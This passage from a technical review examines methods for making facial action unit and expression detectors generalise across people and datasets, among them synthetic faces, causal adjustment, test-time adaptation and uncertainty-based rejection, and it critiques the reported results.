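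The method helped with new people from the same dataset. On BP4D, the average of F1 and accuracy rose from 55.0 to 59.6 per cent, close to the 60.3 per cent of detectors trained on other pictures of the test person. When detectors were trained on either BP4D or DISFA and tested on the other, the score rose from 44.6 to 51.1 per cent. Scores within each dataset rose more, from 54.0 to 61.5 per cent, so the gap grew slightly, from 9.4 to 10.4 points. Hernandez and colleagues write that the method closed much of the gap, but this is true only if the new cross-dataset score is compared with the old within-dataset score. For detectors trained on BP4D and tested on DISFA, the score rose by only 2.1 points, perhaps because the template came from BP4D and the swaps worked less well on DISFA's recordings.

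Hernandez and colleagues trained each detector on only four people, and they expect smaller gains with more people and larger networks. The software also needs pictures of each new person and 50,000 training steps before it can process that person, which rules out live use.

### Balanced synthetic faces

*Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* describes another way to make a detector depend less on who the person is. The researchers copied the expressions of 30 people in BP4D onto 60 computer-generated faces, one male and one female for each person. They then trained the network to produce similar features for a real face and its two synthetic counterparts.

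They also used unlabelled images from the target dataset. Two classifiers share the same features and learn to disagree on the target images as much as possible while still getting the source images right. The training then adjusts the features until the classifiers agree again, which moves the target images away from regions where the source labels leave the answer open. The table shows average F1 for detectors trained on BP4D:

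| Target | No adaptation | Adaptation without synthetic faces | Adaptation with synthetic faces | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISFA | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.427 | 0.623 |
| GFT | 0.290 | 0.369 | 0.393 | 0.488 |

More than half of the gain on each target comes from the adaptation. Another adaptation method reached 0.387 on GFT without synthetic faces. On DISFA, about four fifths of the gain from synthetic faces comes from AU1 (inner brows raised), which rose from 0.314 to 0.460. This is odd, because the researchers say their synthetic faces show eyebrow movements least clearly.

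Some of the gain may also come from reporting action units more often. F1 for AU23 on GFT rose from 0.139 to 0.371, still slightly below the 0.38 that a detector would score by reporting AU23 in every frame. Lowering the detection threshold might have raised F1 by as much.

The detector treated men and women more alike. The ratio of the lower-scoring gender's score to the higher-scoring gender's score rose from 0.73 to 0.80. The average difference in how often the detector reported an action unit in men and in women fell from 8.7 to 1.6 percentage points, though this is an improvement only if the men and women in the recordings moved their faces equally often.

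### Features from a network that draws faces

*FG-Net* (Yin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) detects action units using features from StyleGAN2, a generator trained on a large and varied collection of photographs to draw realistic faces. To draw a face well, a generator has to represent the position and shape of the brows and lips. FG-Net converts a photograph into the generator's code, uses the generator to redraw the face, and collects the features computed in the process. A second network converts these features into a map for each action unit, with positive values where the movement is visible and negative values where it is absent. The detector reports an action unit if the values in that unit's map add up to more than zero.

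The table compares its F1 on new datasets with that of the method with the next highest average:

| Source → target | Method | AU1 | AU2 | AU4 | AU6 | AU12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D → DISFA | FG-Net | 0.613 | 0.705 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.615 | 0.544 |
| BP4D → DISFA | next best | 0.201 | 0.255 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.661 | 0.397 |
| DISFA → BP4D | FG-Net | 0.514 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.496 | 0.618 | 0.490 |
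| DISFA → BP4D | next best | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.640 | 0.735 | 0.468 |

FG-Net's lead comes entirely from the two brow-raising units, AU1 and AU2. It trails on the other three in both directions. Its 0.705 for AU2 on DISFA exceeds the 0.565 of the DISFA-trained detector in the synthetic-face study, a result surprising enough to need replication.

Yin and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed. Leaving out the generator's last layers, which draw fine detail, lowered the average F1 within datasets from 0.663 to 0.651 but raised it across datasets from 0.517 to 0.539. They suspect that these layers carry details specific to one dataset. Replacing the second network with a simpler one lowered the average F1 by 0.03 within datasets and by 0.125 across them, so testing only within datasets would have made the choice seem minor.

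### Causal adjustment for the person

Detectors can also learn people's habits. If a woman in the training data raises her inner brows whenever she smiles, a detector may learn to report AU1 in any smile. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Intervention for Subject-Deconfounded Facial Action Unit Recognition*, treat the person as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look more closely linked than they are. Their method, CIS, tries to remove this influence with the backdoor formula from causal inference:

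$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_s P\big(Y\mid X,\,R=f(X,s)\big)\,P(s)$$

$X$ is the image and $Y$ is the set of action units to predict. The sum runs over the people $s$ in the training data. $R$ stands for the expected relations between action units, such as raised brows in a smile, and $f(X,s)$ gives the relations to expect in image $X$ if the person shown had person $s$'s habits. $P(s)$ is the share of training images that show person $s$. As in the symmetry experiment, $do(X)$ means that the image no longer depends on its usual causes, in this case the person's identity.

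Suppose half of the training images show Anna, who always raises her brows when she smiles, and half show Ben, who never does. A new person smiles, and it is hard to tell whether her brows are raised. The detector would give AU1 a probability of 0.7 with Anna's habits and 0.1 with Ben's. The formula gives $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1=0.4$. An ordinary detector might output 0.7 just because the new person looks like Anna.

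Calculating the sum exactly would take one pass through the network for each training person, so CIS instead stores the average features of each of the 27 or 28 training people and adds a weighted mixture of them to the new face's features. The weights depend partly on a learned match between the new face and each stored person, so the prediction for a face that matches Anna's may still depend more on her habits, which the formula was supposed to prevent. The adjustment also assumes that the person is the only confounder. The causal diagram omits cameras and lighting, although they differ between datasets.

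CIS raised the average F1 of a ResNet34 network from 0.606 to 0.643 on BP4D and from 0.574 to 0.647 on DISFA, and it also improved two other networks. Chen and colleagues tested it only on new people within each dataset. A control module of the same size that ignored identity would show how much of the gain comes from the causal adjustment rather than the extra parameters.

### Learning which action units affect which

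*CausalAffect* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to learn a graph with arrows between action units and from action units to expressions, each with a strength between −1 and 1. In the learned graph, AU12 makes happiness more likely and AU6 makes sadness less likely. The network also adjusts the graph for each picture.

To keep coincidental links out of the graph, they add noise to the network's internal features during training. Adding noise to an action unit's features should change the happiness output if the graph has a strong arrow from that unit to happiness, and leave it unchanged if the arrow is weak. This resembles an intervention test, but the graph determines which changes should matter, so the procedure could reinforce a mistaken arrow as well as a correct one.

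For a detector trained on six datasets together, the noise step raised F1 from 0.613 to 0.667 on BP4D and from 0.664 to 0.715 on DISFA. Adding the other five datasets to the training data raised F1 on DISFA from 0.670 to 0.715 but did not raise it on BP4D. In their main tests, Hu and colleagues always trained on part of the dataset used for testing, so the results do not show whether the learned graph transfers to an unseen dataset.

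The same limit applies to *Learning from Heterogeneity* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which trains a video classifier on simulated changes in visual style and reduces the influence of unusually hard examples. Accuracy on one part of DFEW rose from 68.6 to 73.2 per cent. The study also used FERV39k, whose clips come from 22 kinds of scene, but it used the standard split and did not hold out any kind of scene.

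### Adapting a classifier while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled images it receives in use. Turnbull and colleagues tested eight such methods on their transfers between AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus. Each method adjusted the model once per batch of 16 images. As a control, they also ran each method on test images from the dataset that the classifier was trained on, where there was no shift to correct.

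TENT makes a classifier's predictions more certain by lowering their entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one expression has all the probability. For each batch, it slightly adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers to lower the average entropy, and keeps all other weights fixed. A face with probabilities of 0.55 for happiness and 0.45 for surprise has an entropy of 0.69, and moving them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33. Entropy would fall just as much if the person were really surprised, so TENT can help only if the classifier's most probable answers are mostly right.

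SHOT keeps the final layer fixed and changes the part of the network that produces the features. It starts by giving the faces provisional labels. For each expression, it averages the features of all the faces, counting each face more the higher its probability for that expression, and then assigns every face to the nearest average. It adjusts the features so that the final layer reproduces these labels, while also minimising

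$$\mathcal L_{\text{IM}}=\mathbb E[H(p)]-H(\mathbb E[p])$$

Lowering $\mathbb E[H(p)]$ makes individual predictions more certain, as in TENT. $H(\mathbb E[p])$ is the entropy of the average prediction, and its minus sign means that minimizing SHOT's loss favors a higher value. It is highest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the seven expressions. Without this "diversity" term, the classifier could reduce $\mathbb E[H(p)]$ to zero by labeling every face happy with complete certainty.

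T3A changes only the final layer. It keeps a prototype for each expression, which starts as that expression's weights in that layer. When the classifier is confident about a new face, T3A averages the face's features into the prototype of the predicted expression. It then gives each face the label whose prototype has the largest dot product with the face's features. If happy faces in the new dataset have slightly different features, the prototype for happiness gradually moves towards them.

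The other five methods work as follows:

- EATA works like TENT but skips uncertain and repetitive faces, and keeps important weights near their original values.
- SAR also skips uncertain faces, and looks for settings where small changes in the weights hardly affect the entropy.
- NOTE learns from a stored sample with a balanced mix of predicted expressions, in case similar images arrive together.
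- CoTTA trains the classifier to match a slowly changing copy of itself and randomly resets some weights.
- RoTTA combines a slowly changing copy with a balanced stored sample.

The table shows the accuracy without adaptation, in per cent, and the change in percentage points with each of the three main methods:

| Source → target | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.16 | +2.67 | −1.66 | +2.12 |
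| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.79 | +1.33 | −0.31 | +7.54 |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 49.49 | −0.49 | +6.99 | −0.35 |
| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 74.54 | +0.37 | −14.25 | +1.10 |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.83 | −2.09 | +11.34 | +1.37 |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 80.96 | −0.58 | −13.91 | −1.17 |
| AffectNet + RAF-DB → FERPlus | 70.56 | +3.36 | −5.19 | −0.59 |
| RAF-DB + FERPlus → AffectNet | 46.77 | −2.40 | +3.89 | −5.71 |
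| FERPlus + AffectNet → RAF-DB | 76.96 | +3.48 | −6.52 | −1.83 |
| *No shift:* AffectNet | 66.17 | −0.03 | −2.57 | −1.11 |
| *No shift:* RAF-DB | 92.87 | −0.14 | −23.15 | −1.02 |
| *No shift:* FERPlus | 85.15 | +0.14 | −17.52 | −1.58 |

Averaged over the nine real transfers, TENT gains 0.6 points, T3A gains 0.3 and SHOT loses 2.2. Even the largest gain, SHOT's 11.34 points from FERPlus to AffectNet, recovers less than half of the 24 points lost in that transfer. SAR's results are almost the same as TENT's. EATA, NOTE and RoTTA never change accuracy on a new dataset by more than 0.4 points, and CoTTA always lowers it, by 1 to 11 points.

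The methods also differ in speed. T3A increased the processing time from 125 to 127 milliseconds, while SHOT took 460 milliseconds and CoTTA almost seven seconds.

Turnbull and colleagues conclude that T3A works best when the datasets are dissimilar. Its gains with single sources fit this conclusion, averaging 4.5 points for the least similar pair, 0.9 for the next and about zero for the most similar. But most of this pattern comes from one transfer, AffectNet to FERPlus, where T3A gained 7.54 points. T3A also lowered accuracy in all three transfers from pooled sources.

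### Why SHOT helps on AffectNet and hurts elsewhere

SHOT improved accuracy in all three transfers to AffectNet and in no others. Turnbull and colleagues attribute this to AffectNet's noise. They suggest that SHOT harms performance when the classifier's original predictions are unreliable, because the provisional labels it relies on are then wrong.

The results do not fit this well. SHOT's largest gain came where the original predictions were least accurate, at 42 per cent, and one of its largest losses came on the transfer where they were most accurate, at 81 per cent. When the classifier trained on RAF-DB adapted to RAF-DB's own test images, SHOT lowered its accuracy from almost 93 per cent to 69.72 per cent. Noise in the test labels cannot help SHOT, because SHOT never uses those labels. As shown earlier for transfer losses, random label noise shrinks any difference between two classifiers'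 accuracies, so it should make SHOT's gains on AffectNet look smaller. AffectNet's images may be more ambiguous, but it is unclear why that would help SHOT.

The diversity term offers another explanation. It pushes the classifier to use all seven expressions equally often, which is right for a balanced test set and wrong for any other. If expression $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the test faces, a classifier that gives each answer equally often can be right on at most

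$$\sum_k \min\left(\pi_k,\tfrac17\right)$$

of them. This is 100 per cent for a balanced set. If 40 per cent of the faces are happy, the classifier has to mislabel at least 26 per cent of all faces, because it calls only a seventh of them happy.

AffectNet's standard validation set is balanced across expressions, but FERPlus has few disgusted faces and RAF-DB has far more happy faces than frightened ones. Turnbull and colleagues do not report how many faces of each expression their test sets contained, so the exact ceilings are unknown.

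Accuracy with SHOT does seem to have a ceiling. Without adaptation, the four classifiers tested on RAF-DB score between 72 and 93 per cent, depending on their training data. With SHOT, all four score between 67 and 71 per cent. On FERPlus, the range shrinks from 59–85 to 58–68 per cent. The diversity term could also explain the gains on AffectNet, because a classifier trained on mostly happy and neutral faces will probably give those answers too often on a balanced test set, and the term corrects this.

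Part of the loss may simply come from a learning rate that was too high for SHOT. All the methods used the same rate, but SHOT changes far more of the network than TENT does. This would explain losses on data with no distribution shift, but not an 11-point gain.

Researchers could easily test these explanations by running SHOT again on an equal number of images of each expression from RAF-DB's test set. If class imbalance is the cause, most of the 23-point loss should disappear. They could also remove the diversity term, or count how often SHOT predicts each expression.

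The answer matters outside benchmarks, where expressions are rarely balanced. If a driver's face is neutral in 90 per cent of frames, a classifier that chose each of the seven expressions equally often could be right at most 24 per cent of the time. TENT could cause a different problem for an action-unit detector whose threshold is too high. Lowering the entropy of a probability of 0.3 moves it towards zero, so the detector would miss even more action units.

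### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by not answering when it is uncertain. The uncertainty may come from an ambiguous expression, which people would also disagree about, or from an image unlike the training data. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) argue that a system should report an ambiguous face as ambiguous but reject an unfamiliar image or pass it to a person.

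To tell the two apart, they trained five copies of a network on FERPlus with different random starting conditions. If copy $k$ gives the probabilities $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is their average, the uncertainty splits into

$$H_{\text{total}}=H(\bar p),\qquad H_{\text{ambiguous}}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}H(p_k),\qquad H_{\text{unfamiliar}}=H_{\text{total}}-H_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

If every copy gives a face equal probabilities for fear and surprise, their predictions match, so $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is zero and all of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. $H_{\text{ambiguous}}$ is zero when some copies give fear a probability of 1 and the others give surprise a probability of 1, because all of the uncertainty then comes from the differences between their predictions.

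The routing rule first rejects any image whose $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is above a threshold. For the remaining images, the system reports the expression as ambiguous if $H_{\text{ambiguous}}$ is above a separate threshold, and gives an ordinary answer otherwise.

$H_{\text{ambiguous}}$ tracked disagreement among FERPlus's ten annotators fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. Detecting unfamiliar images was harder. The researchers damaged test images with noise, blur, pixelation, changed brightness or a covered centre. At the highest severity, $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ separated damaged from undamaged images with an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the confidence of a single network. On covered faces, $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ did worse than the single network's confidence. Across all severities, $H_{\text{ambiguous}}$ detected damage almost as well as $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$, with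 an AUC of 0.587 against 0.599, so the two measures overlap a great deal.

For the routing test, Inoshita and Ueno mixed equal numbers of damaged and undamaged images and set the threshold to reject 70 per cent of the damaged ones. The rule kept 18.0 per cent of the ambiguous undamaged faces, compared with 9.8 per cent for a rule based on plain confidence. They call this a 1.8-fold improvement, but the rule still rejected 82 per cent of the ambiguous faces, a larger share than of the damaged images it was meant to reject. Rejecting 70 per cent of all images at random would have kept 30 per cent of the ambiguous faces, though it would also have rejected many clear ones. A version that learned to combine several measures of uncertainty did better, but its AUC for this task was 0.48, still slightly worse than chance.

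The rule also fails to detect the shift between real datasets. Accuracy was 86 per cent on FERPlus and 71 per cent on RAF-DB, yet $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ separated the two with an AUC of only 0.54. Inoshita and Ueno see this as desirable, because they consider RAF-DB a benign change. A loss of 15 points seems too large to call benign, even if labelling differences cause some of it. The measure worked better on 176 pictures that did not show a face, with an AUC of 0.75.

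If the only aim is to make fewer errors, plain confidence is better than $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ for choosing which images to reject. Averaged over all possible shares of rejected images, the error rate on the remaining images was 7.3 per cent with plain confidence and 8.6 per cent with $H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$. Plain confidence also needs one network instead of five.

### Whether any of these methods makes outputs more stable

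None of these experiments showed an improvement in intervention stability, because they measured F1, accuracy or uncertainty over sets of images, not how often the output changes when a tester alters one property of a face. *CausalAffect* comes closest, but its noise changes features inside the network. The penalty that Huynh and colleagues used for pain detection did make outputs more stable, but again only under changes inside the network.

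The synthetic faces would make a flip test easy because each recorded expression exists on both a male and a female face. Researchers could count how often a detector's predicted action units differ between the two faces, with and without the training meant to make their features similar. They would have to use expressions left out of that training, and trained coders would have to check that both faces show the same movement, especially in the brows.

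Test-time adaptation complicates tests that compare a model's labels for a face before and after an edit. The model changes with every batch, so it can label the same photograph differently at different times. Testers have to restore the same weights before showing each version, or adaptation will cause some of the label changes. Showing the model the same unedited photograph twice, with other faces in between, would measure how often adaptation alone changes the label.

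A system that rejects some faces can also look more stable than it is, because it is most likely to reject borderline faces, whose labels flip most easily. Testers should therefore report how many faces the system rejected and count a change from a label to a rejection as a change in output.
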